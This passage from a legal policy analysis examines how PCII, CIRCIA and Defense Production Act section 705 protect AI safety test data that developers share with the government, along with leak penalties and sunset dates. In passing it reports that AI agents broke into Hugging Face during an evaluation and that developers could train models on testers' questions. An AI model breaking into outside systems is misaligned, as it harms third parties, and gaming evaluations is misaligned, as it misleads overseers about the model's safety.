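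CISA describes this protection as applying in a broad range of proceedings but to a narrow range of documents. It covers an email sent to check a fact for the report, but not a forensic study that the company commissioned to find out how the attackers got in, even if staff later copied parts of the study into the report. The underlying facts aren't protected either. In CISA's example, an investigator could not attach a report to a warrant application but could use the information in the report to support it.

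Under the same rule, the developer could withhold the report it wrote for CAISI but not the test logs behind it. It could also lose protection for a draft it circulated for another reason, such as briefing its directors. A careful company would write separate documents for the government and for its own staff. The plaintiff would then not get a convenient summary, but could still assemble much of the same account with good lawyers and access to the logs.

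PCII may protect more documents. The statute bars only "direct" use in a civil action, and some people had suggested that a plaintiff could therefore obtain the information in discovery as long as it did not become evidence at trial. DHS rejected this in 2006 because it considered discovery itself a direct use. It also said that the protection covers drafts and copies the submitter keeps, and the submitter's discussions with DHS.

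A court might not go that far. After *Loper Bright*, judges need not defer to DHS's interpretation. A plaintiff could also cite the Santa Clara County case, which left the submitter's own copy unprotected. That case concerned a public-records request, not discovery, but the plaintiff could argue that the developer's files likewise remain ordinary records.

### Privilege and liability for submitting

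A company's confidential communications with its lawyers are usually privileged, so opponents in a lawsuit can't obtain them. The company can lose the privilege by showing them to an outsider. Most federal appeals courts do not let a company share privileged material with a government agency and still withhold it from private plaintiffs.

PCII and CIRCIA both provide that submitting information does not waive any privilege or other legal protection. Section 705 has no such provision. CISA reads the CIRCIA provision to cover every federal and state privilege, including the protection for material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Under a similar provision, the developer could give CAISI its lawyers' assessment of the safeguard failure without making it available to plaintiffs. But these provisions preserve only existing privileges, and an engineer's ordinary description of a flaw is usually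 not privileged.

The developer could also face a lawsuit for making the submission. Suppose its contract with one of the two early customers required it to keep the customer's name secret, and the customer sued because the name appeared in the report to CAISI. CIRCIA requires courts to dismiss a suit based "solely" on the submission of a report. It does not protect a company from liability for the incident itself, as when, in CISA's example, the company's violation of state consumer protection law made the attack possible. The PCII statute has no similar bar.

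If the government compels information under the Defense Production Act, the developer could rely on section 707. As printed in the U.S. Code, the section says nobody is liable for damages or penalties for conduct "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the act. This protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Commerce had demanded the customer's name in its 2024 AI survey, the developer could have answered with little worry about breaching its contract, even if President Biden had exceeded his authority under the act.

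Section 707 protects only compliance. It would not cover details the developer volunteered beyond what Commerce asked for, and it would not excuse the safeguard failure. It also does not create a defense to antitrust claims, which could matter if several developers compared test results. Section 708 does offer an antitrust defense, but only for voluntary agreements that the President initiates and the government approves and actively supervises.

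### The enforcement actions of 2026

The government took several actions against AI companies in 2026. There is no public sign that CAISI's test data prompted any of them, so these restrictions might not have prevented them.

In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

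The FTC sought information directly from the companies, so a restriction on the government's copies of test data would have made little difference. CIRCIA's wording might have let a company refuse to give the FTC a report it had made to CAISI, because the rule on evidence covers proceedings before a "regulatory body". The company would first have to show that an investigation is a proceeding, and it would still have to produce its internal records. PCII's limit applies to a "civil action". DHS reads that as civil litigation "in any form or forum", which may not include an investigation before anyone has sued.

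Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints describe harm to users, including encouragement of delusions and dangerous medical advice, and the states can document such harm from users' conversations. Test data would be more useful for showing that a company knew its safety claims were false. PCII and CIRCIA would both keep a report to CAISI out of such a case, though CIRCIA would still let the states use the company's internal emails to prove what it knew.

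California's suit against OpenAI is closer to CIRCIA's subject. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If Hugging Face had reported the break-in under CIRCIA, the ban on regulatory use would have protected Hugging Face, not OpenAI. California could not have introduced the report as evidence, but it could have used the facts in it to investigate OpenAI.

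Commerce's export controls on Anthropic are the hardest case, because developers most fear an order to withdraw a product. Commerce acted on June 12, and the models returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions...* (2026), a Lawfare article on how the administration has come to license AI models in practice. Amazon had raised concerns, so the government had at least one source outside the testing program.

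Suppose CAISI had also warned Commerce, and CIRCIA's wording had covered the warning. If Amazon had described the same problem, Commerce would not have learned of it solely through testing and could still have issued the order. If CAISI had been the only source, the ban on regulation would have applied, but Commerce could have replied that it was preventing a specific threat of serious harm, which is a permitted purpose. CIRCIA does not state which provision would prevail, although the ban is more specific.

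PCII's wording would have led to an argument about whether the order served to protect infrastructure. Section 705 would not have restricted Commerce at all.

### Refused contracts and delayed releases

CIRCIA bars governments from using reports "to regulate", but section 681e does not define the word. An agency that reads a test report and decides not to buy the model is acting as a customer, so the ban probably doesn't apply. Debarment, which shuts a company out of federal contracts generally, looks more like a penalty, and a court might treat it as enforcement. CISA's proposal provides for referring companies to debarment officials when they fail to report, but not because of what an honest report contains.

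Even if a refusal to buy is not regulation, a federal agency would still need a permitted purpose for using the report. An agency that avoids installing a model with a known security flaw is protecting its own systems, which qualifies. Rejecting an office chatbot because its model gave too much help in a pathogen test would be harder to justify. PCII would restrict the agency more, because it limits every use by officials, including purchasing.

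If the government required testing as a condition of its contracts, a complete ban on using test data in purchasing would force the buyer to ignore the results of the test it had demanded. A more workable rule might let the buyer use the results for that purchase but stop other agencies from using them to punish the developer.

Officials can order a developer to postpone a release, which is ordinary regulation, but they can also ask informally. Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice. An informal request leaves the developer with no order to challenge in court, and officials may never reveal what information prompted it.

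Asking a developer to fix a flaw before release is a normal part of testing, and a use restriction that prevented such requests would defeat the purpose of sharing the data. The developer's main worry is being punished for refusing. If officials threaten export controls or the loss of contracts, the request works much like an order, but a court would find little in CIRCIA's wording to help it distinguish a request from a threat.

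### The objection that use restrictions shelter wrongdoing

Adams (2006), in *DHS Fails to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, warned that the PCII rule "opens the door to misuse by the private sector". She was concerned about public access to safety information, but a similar objection applies to use restrictions. A developer that expected trouble over a safeguard failure could send the government a full account before anyone asked, then argue that officials could not use the account against it.

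DHS strengthened this objection in 2006 by deciding that a document keeps its PCII protection even if a later law requires companies to submit the same information. DHS could demand the information again under the new law, but it could not freely use the copy that the company had volunteered.

A troubling example is a developer that tells CAISI its safeguards don't meet a federal contract's requirements, then certifies to the buyer a month later that they do. A False Claims Act suit is a civil action, so the wording of both PCII and CIRCIA would keep the report to CAISI out of it. PCII would let prosecutors use the report if the false certification were a crime, but CIRCIA's list of crimes does not appear to include ordinary contract fraud.

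Supporters can reply that the developer remains liable for what it did. The government can still subpoena the test logs and question the engineers, and a PCII submission does not satisfy any other duty to report. Without the protection, the developer might never have written the report, in which case the government would not have had it to use anyway.

That reply is fairly convincing for voluntary testing but much weaker if the law requires the report, because the report would then exist with or without the restriction.

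The rule from *Kastigar* also depends on regulators having another way to discover the problem. Neighbors may notice a chemical leak, but the developer and CAISI may be the only ones who know about a safeguard failure in an unreleased model. If regulators could not use CAISI's knowledge even as a lead, they might learn of the failure only after someone had exploited it. That is a strong reason not to copy the rule for AI test data, even though a narrower restriction would leave the developer open to a subpoena for the same facts.

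## Who inside government may see the data, and penalties for leaks

A rule against misusing the safeguard report is easier to keep when few officials have read it. Of the three regimes, only PCII checks readers individually. Under CIRCIA, reports go quickly to other federal agencies, with limits on what those agencies can do with them. Section 705 barely addresses sharing inside the government.

### PCII's authorized users

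People in government may see PCII only after becoming authorized users. The Department of Homeland Security's *PCII Protections from Disclosure* (2016) requires users to have training in how to handle the information, homeland security responsibilities, and a need to know the particular information. Anyone who is not a federal employee must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Users repeat the training every year, according to CISA's *PCII Program Products Catalog* (2025). Before sharing a document, they must check the program's database or ask its office to confirm that the recipient is a current user, as CISA's *Sharing PCII* (2024) explains.

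These conditions would keep the safeguard report from most officials, including most of CISA's own staff, and might also keep it from some people who should read it. For example, a Commerce Department chemist who tests whether models help with nerve agents may not count as having homeland security responsibilities under the 2002 act, because the act is about infrastructure.

The program's regulations, in eCFR, add rules for contractors and states. A contractor can receive PCII only after a program official certifies that its work serves the act's purposes, and it needs written approval to pass the information on. A state normally signs an arrangement promising to use every available legal defense against releasing PCII under its own records laws. It also agrees to treat leaks by its staff as violations of its criminal law or employee rules.

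In a crisis, the department's guidance in *Using & Disseminating PCII* lets someone become a temporary user by reading the cover sheet, informally agreeing to follow the rules, and promising to take the training within 30 days. This makes sense during an attack on a power grid, but it relaxes the controls just when many people want the information.

The government can also share information derived from PCII outside the program. A government analysis needs PCII markings only if it quotes a submission or refers, even implicitly, to the submitter or the information submitted. CISA may also use PCII to write public warnings if it protects anything that is proprietary or likely to identify the submitter. For example, it could warn power companies about a new kind of attack code without naming the developer whose model wrote it.

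### Congress, auditors and criminal investigators

The statute lets officials disclose PCII without the submitter's consent to further a criminal investigation or prosecution. They may also give it without consent to either house of Congress, to a committee with jurisdiction over the subject, and to the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

CISA's regulations extend the criminal exception to state, local and foreign investigations, as long as a federal law enforcement official coordinates the disclosure. They also let the department's inspector general see PCII. An official who discloses PCII to Congress, the auditors or investigators must notify the program's manager in writing at the time, but the regulations do not require anyone to tell the submitter.

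The statute permits these disclosures but does not require them. In 2016, though, the department described them as mandatory when one of these bodies asked, and said it would ensure that recipients of PCII were authorized and trained. It has little power to enforce that in Congress. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for what they say in a hearing or on the floor, so a senator could not be prosecuted for reading the safeguard report aloud there.

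### CIRCIA's 24-hour rule

Under CIRCIA, CISA must make each report available within 24 hours to the federal departments that oversee the affected industry and to other "appropriate" agencies. The President or a designee decides which agencies are appropriate.

CIRCIA limits the use, disclosure and retention of reports to a list of permitted purposes, such as protecting information systems. It does not require the people who read them to have special training or sign anything. CISA must also handle reports consistently with procedures under the 2015 Information Sharing Act, which calls for audit capabilities and for sanctions against federal staff who knowingly misuse shared data.

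The 24-hour rule suits an attack in progress. If someone stole a developer's weights, several agencies could start looking for the thief the same day. The safeguard report is less urgent unless someone is already using the method it describes, and sending it to a dozen agencies overnight would mostly create more copies that could leak.

The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* requires CISA to remove the identity of the victim that reported an incident before giving the information to infrastructure owners or the public. State governments, security companies and researchers get anonymized accounts of attack campaigns and trends. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, congressional leaders and two committees will get monthly briefings on the number of reports, trends in them, and how the government has used them. Unlike the PCII statute, the section on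 protecting reports has no express exception that lets committees or auditors see the reports themselves.

Anonymity protects a bank well because it is one of thousands, but it would give little protection to the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Even without the developer's name, a warning that thieves had stolen an unreleased model with unusual hacking capabilities might identify the developer to anyone in the industry.

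### Section 705 and other agencies

Section 705 does not specify whether giving confidential information to another agency counts as disclosing it. The clause that Congress repealed in 1992, quoted in the notes to the U.S. Code, barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency". A developer could argue that Congress therefore understood "disclose" to include sharing between agencies. The government would answer that Congress mentioned agencies when it wanted to restrict sharing with them, and that the surviving ban does not mention them. This reading is probably stronger, because the section gives its powers to the President, who carries out the Defense Production Act through many agencies.

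Commerce's survey rules, in BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys*, repeat the ban but do not say whether an agency that requests a study sees each company's answers or only the finished study. Other agencies often request these studies and work with BIS to choose which companies to survey. If the Pentagon requested a study of AI developers, it might therefore read confidential answers from companies whose products it was considering buying.

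### Penalties for leaks

The criminal penalties are light, and their main difference is whom they cover.

| Regime | Who can be punished for a leak | Maximum prison term | Loss of federal job |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCII | Federal officers and employees | One year | Required |
| CIRCIA | Nobody under its section on protecting reports; the Trade Secrets Act may cover federal staff | One year under that act | Required under that act |
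| Section 705 | Any person | One year | Not mentioned |

All three can also bring a fine. Section 705 sets it at $10,000, but general federal sentencing law allows up to $100,000 for an individual convicted of a misdemeanor of this grade.

The PCII penalty applies only to knowing disclosures and the section 705 penalty only to willful ones, so an official who carelessly emailed the safeguard report to the wrong address would commit neither crime. The PCII penalty also does not cover contractors or state employees. The department has warned that they may face prosecution, but prosecutors would have to charge them under another law. The program can cut off their access, and their employers can dismiss them.

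Any prosecutions for leaking PCII or section 705 information have attracted little notice. There are few reported cases even under the much broader Trade Secrets Act. In one, a federal appeals court in 1989 upheld the conviction of a customs officer who had passed on the results of background checks.

Tax law is much tougher. It makes leaking a tax return a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and it covers contractors. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who gave reporters the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans, was sentenced to the full five years in 2024. The threat of prison had not deterred him, but prosecutors thought the penalty worth pursuing.

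An official who sold model weights to a rival or a foreign government would face far heavier charges under the laws on trade secret theft and espionage. The misdemeanors matter more when an official shows the safeguard report to a reporter or, as a favor, to a friend at another company.

### What the submitter can do about a leak

PCII regulations require anyone with access to the information to report a suspected loss or unauthorized disclosure immediately. If the program confirms it, officials must tell the company that submitted the information, unless doing so could hamper the investigation or harm another law enforcement or security interest. Prompt notice would let the developer block the leaked method before many people tried it. Neither section 705 nor CIRCIA's section on protecting reports contains a similar duty.

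None of the three regimes gives the company a right to sue for damages over a leak, although taxpayers have that right. Kenneth Griffin, a hedge fund founder whose records Littlejohn leaked, sued the Internal Revenue Service and dropped the case in 2024 after the agency publicly apologized.

A developer would have to rely on more general law. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug company alleged that the Food and Drug Administration had posted its trade secrets online. The D.C. Circuit let the company pursue damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits against the government for wrongful acts.

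The Constitution may also help developers, because it requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could have a property right in data it had given the Environmental Protection Agency, and that disclosing the data could be a taking if Congress had promised to keep them secret. A confidentiality statute for AI might therefore strengthen a developer's claim to compensation. But the argument is stronger for an official decision to publish than for a leak by an employee who broke the rules, and compensation would not recover stolen model weights.

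### The 2024 intrusion into CISA

These penalties do not deter a hacker beyond the reach of American courts. On January 19, 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in products from Ivanti, whose software lets staff connect to office systems remotely. Four days later, an intruder began breaking into CISA using flaws in Ivanti products. CISA said it had "rapidly complied" with its own order, in a reply that Grassley (2025), a senator investigating the incident, attached to a follow-up letter.

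The intrusion compromised two systems. CISA Gateway held information about critical infrastructure, and the Chemical Security Assessment Tool held what chemical plants had submitted under a federal antiterrorism program. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists the chemical data that the intruder might have reached:

- the quantities of dangerous chemicals at each plant and how it stored them
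- assessments of the plants' vulnerabilities
- security plans, which could describe alarms, barriers and computer defenses
- personal details of people whom the government had checked for terrorist ties
- user accounts

The personal details belonged to 506,191 people. Federal law restricted the release of the plants' security information. Congress had let the program expire six months before the intrusion, but the government was still storing the data.

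CISA said publicly that it had found no evidence that anyone had taken data or gone beyond the Ivanti device, that it had encrypted the chemical data, and that the keys were hidden from the intruder. But in April 2024, during the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security had told Congress that copies of the keys were stored within the same system. It also wrote that CISA had limited visibility into this "antiquated" system and "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Nearly a year later, Grassley was still asking whether the intruder had taken any of the personal data.

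The people affected were slow to learn of the breach. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes that the outlet's parent company reported the attack in March 2024, and that CISA confirmed it had taken two systems offline. CISA held its first webinar for affected companies on June 24, five months after the intrusion. It had never collected contact details for the people it vetted, so it asked the plants to notify them. If an AI developer waited five months to learn that its safeguard report had been stolen, it would probably have released the model by then.

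### Weights and safeguard failures as targets

Model weights and details of safeguard failures are more attractive to thieves than most of what companies report to the government, because a thief can use them directly. A chemical plant's security plan is useful only to someone prepared to attack that plant, and the operator can respond to a leak by moving cameras and changing locks.

CIRCIA requires CISA to protect reports to at least the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, where a breach could do serious harm. A higher standard covers systems where the harm could be severe or catastrophic. The weights of a model that can write working attack code belong under that higher standard, so CIRCIA's minimum would be too low for them.

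Weights and reports also need different defenses. Encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer usually has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder on that computer might copy them. The weights of a leading model are very large files, though, so an agency that watches its network closely has a chance of noticing the transfer. The safeguard report is only a few pages long, so someone could leak it in a single email.

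### Testing without handing over copies

The surest way to prevent the theft of model weights from the government is not to give the government a copy. If CAISI tests a model remotely, on the developer's servers, an intruder at CAISI could steal the testers' questions, notes and results, but not the weights. The intruder might also steal the testers' passwords, but the developer could cancel them.

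This arrangement also has a legal advantage. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA did not cover a private research group's raw data, even though the government had funded the study and had a right to obtain the data. Test logs that stay on the developer's servers should likewise fall outside FOIA until an agency obtains them.

When testers query a model on the developer's servers, the developer can see every question and could train the model to do better on them. The testers also have to trust that the model answering them is the one the developer will release, and they have no copy to examine if something goes wrong later. CAISI's research with OpenMined on private evaluation methods may eventually help keep test questions from developers, but classified tests will probably still require a copy of the model on the government's network.

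Remote testing protects the safeguard report less, because the report's description of the method is itself dangerous. The developer could show the report to testers at its own offices and let them take nothing away, but they would still remember the method, and they would have to write something down to warn anyone else.

### Trusted partners outside government

Under Executive Order 14409, unreleased models also go to "trusted partners" outside the government, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Officials have withheld the partners' names.

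The order, published in the Federal Register, attaches confidentiality and insider-risk requirements to the government's own access. The clause on trusted partners has no such requirements, although the unpublished framework may supply them. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get these models where appropriate. These organizations badly need better defenses, but their weak security might also make it easier for a hacker to steal a password from one of them than from the developer. A stolen password would let the hacker use the model until the developer noticed and closed the account, but it would not give the hacker the weights.

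Partners may learn what an unreleased model can do and where its safeguards are weak. Neither the criminal penalties for leaking PCII nor the Trade Secrets Act covers a partner's employees. Section 705 covers any person, but only for information the government obtained under that section.

The developer's protection would therefore come mainly from its own contract with each partner. In one respect this is better than its protection against the government, because the developer could sue a partner that broke a promise of secrecy, seeking damages and a court order to stop further disclosure. The developer would have to insist on a signed agreement before giving a partner access, even if officials had suggested the partner and wanted the partner to start immediately.

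## How long protection lasts and who can lift it

A developer that submits its safeguard report this month needs future officials to keep it secret. The June executive order cannot guarantee that, because a later President can revoke it, as President Trump revoked the order behind the 2024 AI survey. A statute binds later administrations, but its protection can still end if the statute expires, an official decides to disclose the information, or a particular record loses its protected status.

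### Laws that expire

The PCII statute and CIRCIA's protections have no end date, though Congress could repeal them. CIRCIA's mandatory reporting will start only when CISA finishes its delayed rule. The Defense Production Act and the 2015 Information Sharing Act each expire on a set date unless Congress renews them.

The 2015 act has had four expiry dates in about fifteen months. The first was September 30, 2025. Congress did not renew the act in time, and it lapsed on October 1, as a government shutdown began. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), the funding act that ended the shutdown, became law on November 12. As part of that deal, Congress revived the 2015 act until January 30, 2026, and early in 2026 it moved the date to September 30, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The latest extension runs only to December 11, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily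 extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

The Defense Production Act now also expires on December 11. Congress had extended it many times, most recently through September, as the law professor Rozenshtein noted that February in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaced the September date. The Senate passed the package 90-6 and the House 370-48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and it became law on September 2.

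Both laws therefore remain in force until December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would fund the government until March 19, 2027. Moving the funding date does not extend either law, because the September act set their expiration dates in separate clauses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), a pending bill that a House committee has sent to the floor, would give that act a longer renewal.

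A developer's secrets could lose their protection because of a dispute unrelated to those secrets. The lopsided votes suggest that few members want these laws to disappear, but the 2015 act also had supporters in 2025 and still lapsed. Its critics object to its breadth and its effect on privacy, and the Defense Production Act gives the President much more controversial powers than section 705.

### Information submitted before a lapse

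A savings clause keeps a law in effect for things that happened before it expired. The 2015 act has a good one, in 6 U.S.C. 1510(b). The act's provisions, including the FOIA exemption and the limits on regulators, continue to apply indefinitely to information that companies shared under the act before it expired.

Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a web browser, and the developer reports it to CISA on December 10. If the act lapses the next night, the report stays protected, but the clause does not cover further details the developer sends on December 14. Congress could later renew the act retroactively, but the developer would have to decide whether to send the details before knowing if it will.

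The clause also means that a lapse would not stop the government from using the act to withhold the AI testing records it withholds now. Officials created those records by September 2026, so the records would keep whatever protection, if any, the act gives them.

Section 705 is much less secure. Section 717(a) of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) ends all of title VII on the sunset date except sections 707, 708 and 721. This includes section 705, so both the power to demand information and the ban on disclosing that information would lapse. The protection for companies' filings about foreign takeovers would survive because it is in section 721, and so would section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying the act.

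The act has a savings clause, section 717(c), which allows any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into" under the act before the sunset to still be carried out. Most of the rest of the clause concerns loans and payments, and no part of it mentions information.

A developer that answered the 2024 AI survey could argue that the government's promise of confidentiality was a commitment. The government could reply that nobody "entered into" anything, because the survey was mandatory and its confidentiality came from the statute and regulations. Congress has also written clearer exceptions when it wanted them, as in 1975, when it provided that the act's expiration would not end certain presidential powers over energy supplies. The developer's argument would be stronger if it had negotiated a written promise before submitting its report, but I would not expect a court to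 find a permanent secrecy rule in this clause.

The survey answers would not immediately become public, because Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would still apply. The developer could also cite section 705 as proof that the government had promised confidentiality when it collected the answers. But the developer would lose a ban on disclosure that applies to any person, including contractors whom the Trade Secrets Act may not cover.

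The criminal penalty would also not apply to someone who leaked information after the act expired, because that person would not have violated section 705. Prosecutors could still charge someone for an earlier leak, because a general federal law, 1 U.S.C. 109, allows prosecution for violations committed before a temporary statute expired. Congress could not make the later leaks punishable by renewing the act retroactively, because the Constitution forbids punishing people for conduct that was not a crime when they did it.

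### The President's power to disclose

Even while section 705 is in force, subsection (d) allows disclosure without the submitter's consent if the President decides that secrecy works against the national defense.

The President has to find that secrecy is harmful, which is a stricter test than finding that publication would be useful. But the subsection does not require evidence, written reasons, or notice to the company. The company also might not get the notice that agencies give before releasing business information under FOIA, because the President could disclose the information without a FOIA request.

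The President might not make the decision personally, because a 2012 executive order delegated most of the powers in title VII, probably including this one, to the heads of agencies. The delegation would matter if the developer sued. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review the President's own decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. They can review a cabinet secretary's, though they usually defer to the executive branch on defense questions. The Trade Secrets Act might not help the developer either, since it permits disclosures that another law authorizes, and a valid section 705 determination would probably count as authorization.

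Suppose Commerce had used section 705 to demand the safeguard report a month before the model's release. Officials might reasonably decide that power companies needed to know the method immediately to prepare for attacks. A year after release, with the flaw repaired, it would be harder to argue that secrecy was hurting national defense. But a new administration might want to publish the report to justify stricter controls on AI, and the subsection lets the executive branch decide whether secrecy is hurting national defense.

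There is no public sign that any President has used this power to disclose what AI developers submitted, but the possibility may still affect how developers negotiate. Rozenshtein recounts that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms. That threat probably involved title I, the act's main power to compel production, rather than the disclosure power. But Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, as saying that the mere availability of such a power can be "sufficient leverage". A developer in a similar dispute might worry about what the government could publish.

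The PCII statute gives the submitting company more control. Disclosure outside the statute's purposes and few exceptions requires the company's written consent, and no official can waive that requirement by finding that publication would benefit the country.

CISA can issue public warnings without that consent, but the Secretary of Homeland Security or one of a few senior CISA officials normally has to approve them. Whether CISA consults the submitter depends on how urgent the warning is. CISA could not use a warning simply to publish the safeguard report.

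CIRCIA has no presidential override like the one in section 705. It also has no procedure for lifting a report's protection with the company's consent, although the company can publish its own account of the incident at any time.

### How PCII loses its status

Once CISA has validated a document as PCII, only the program's manager can remove the marking. Under the eCFR, this can happen only if the submitter asks in writing for the protection to end, or if the program determines that the information was customarily in the public domain when it was submitted.

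The second ground applies only to mistakes made at the start, not to information that becomes public later. If the developer publishes a full account of the safeguard failure two years after the model's release, CISA's copy of the report remains PCII until the developer asks for a change.

A leak does not end the protection either. The regulations define the public domain as information "lawfully, properly, and regularly disclosed" to the public, so a stolen report on a newspaper's website would not be in the public domain. They also exclude information about the security of a system, facility or operation from the public domain. Read literally, this would protect information about a security flaw even if the developer had already described the flaw on its blog. A court might reject that reading, because the statute covers only information "not customarily in the public domain".

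If CISA thinks it was wrong to mark a document as PCII, it follows the same procedure as for a new submission that fails to qualify, so the developer can apparently ask CISA to return or destroy the document. Even if a journalist persuaded CISA that a report should never have been PCII, the agency might then no longer have it to release. If CISA removes the marking, it must tell everyone who received the document.

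The PCII marking protects the government's copy of the information, not the facts. An outside researcher who discovers the same way around the safeguards is free to publish it. But a CISA employee who confirmed the researcher's account by quoting the marked report could still be disclosing PCII, even though the method was already public.

Under FOIA case law, a requester might get around the marking by showing that the exact information requested is already public. In *Cottone v. Reno* (1999), a prisoner asked for wiretap recordings that prosecutors had played at his trial. A federal statute generally kept such recordings secret, but the D.C. Circuit ordered their release because they had become part of a permanent public record. If pages of the safeguard report became a public exhibit at a trial, CISA might have to release them. General news coverage of the flaw would not be enough.

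These rules about status are in regulations, so a future administration could change them without Congress. For example, it could allow protection to be lifted once a flaw has been repaired. It would have to conduct a rulemaking and explain why the change fit the statute, and companies would probably object if the change applied to documents they had already submitted. The new rule could not remove the statute's FOIA exemption for information that still qualified.

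### How long a safeguard failure stays sensitive

Permanent protection makes sense only if the information stays dangerous, and it is hard to tell how long a safeguard failure will stay dangerous. The developer's first repair may block the exact wording in the report but not a slight variation. Even a complete repair covers only models that the developer controls. If someone has stolen the weights or the developer has published them, the method of bypassing the safeguard will keep working on those copies indefinitely, and it may work on other models too.

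A model's release date is a poor guide to when secrecy about its test results should end. Before release, a report describing a flaw in the model could help both rivals and attackers. After release, rivals have less to learn from the report, but far more people have access to the model, so the attack method may become more dangerous on release day if the flaw hasn't been fixed. The danger falls when a repair works, and falls further when nobody uses the old model.

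Other parts of the report lose their sensitivity at different rates. The two early customers may announce within weeks that they are using the model. The success rate of an old attack will soon matter mainly to researchers who want to know whether safeguards are improving.

The developer may want secrecy for longer than public safety requires. If it falsely certified to a federal buyer that its safeguards worked, the government would have at least six years, and in some cases ten, to sue under the False Claims Act. The test report would be valuable evidence throughout, even if the method it describes for bypassing the safeguards had stopped working after a month.

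Other federal secrecy rules have time limits. The 2009 order on classification requires officials to set a date or event for declassification, normally no more than 25 years away, with exceptions for a few especially sensitive subjects. Since 2016, FOIA has barred agencies from using the privilege for internal deliberations to withhold records 25 or more years old. Special protection for results from a cooperative research agreement usually lasts no more than five years.

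PCII protection has no such limit. A report on a flaw that was fixed long ago, in a model nobody runs anymore, could stay secret after the developer has gone out of business, and the regulations do not specify who could then ask for its release. A fixed term would prevent this, though different parts of the report might need different terms.

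## Evidence on whether confidentiality brings in more information

The main argument for a new statute rests on the assumption that developers will share more with the government if the law protects what they share. Congress made the same assumption about infrastructure owners in 2002. In 2001, its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had found that industry was formally passing on very little information or none. According to the Congressional Research Service, the official whose office was supposed to receive the information partly blamed uncertainty about FOIA. PCII gave companies much of the protection they had asked for, so its record is a fair place to start.

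### PCII's slow start

The program opened in February 2004. By late July it had received 19 submissions, all in response to a request for specific information, and had rejected six, according to FCW's *Pondering private infrastructure data* (2004). The program's director said he had learned that companies don't send in information just because an office exists to receive it.

The technology industry had lobbied for the law. But a year after the launch, the industry's main group for sharing security information, whose members included Microsoft, Oracle and Intel, had submitted nothing. In The Register's *US info-sharing initiative called a flop* (2005), the group's director of operations complained that companies could not control where DHS sent their information, or even find out where it had gone. Electric companies disliked having to file on paper.

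Both industries were sharing information with DHS outside PCII. The electric companies used their own secure messaging system, and the technology group took companies' names out of its reports before sending them. PCII's low numbers therefore understate what the government was learning. Removing names would work less well for AI developers, because there are so few of them that readers could more easily guess which one a report came from.

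GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) examined the program in more depth. Between May 2005 and February 2006, GAO auditors reviewed the program's rules, procedures and controls, and interviewed federal and state officials, public interest groups and trade associations for industries such as chemicals, oil and electricity. They did not compare companies that used PCII with similar companies that didn't. The review is good evidence of what people said kept companies from using the program, but it can't show how much each reason mattered.

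By January 2006 the program had received 289 submissions, about 15 times the total in July 2004 but still few for a program that covered most of the country's vital industries. It had validated 266 of them, rejected 14 and was still reviewing eight. One company had withdrawn its submission.

Some of the reasons GAO heard were about the protection itself. DHS decided which officials saw a submission, and companies had to send it to DHS even if they had a closer relationship with another agency. No court had tested the statute, and lawyers were reluctant to rely on it until one did.

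Companies also had reasons not to share that had little to do with confidentiality. DHS had not told them what information it needed or how it would use it, and it had not yet issued any warnings based on PCII. Companies could easily imagine the risks of sharing, but they couldn't see what they would get in return.

GAO also describes two cases in which information was apparently shared only because it would be protected. In one, DHS's cyber staff received information about an incident and said the owners would not have provided it without the statute. In the other, a state refused to give the Federal Emergency Management Agency some information unless the agency could protect it. The agency had the state submit it through PCII and used it to develop advice on dam security.

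These cases are the most direct evidence that a confidentiality statute can bring in information. But there are only two in two years, and both accounts come from the officials who received the information. The information was also not always very useful. A National Security Agency official, who had used PCII once, told GAO that it had some value but did not change the conclusions of his office's investigation.

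### PCII after 2006

DHS's final rule of September 2006 dealt with several of the complaints, including the one about having to send everything directly to DHS. GAO (2006) lists all four of its recommendations to DHS as implemented.

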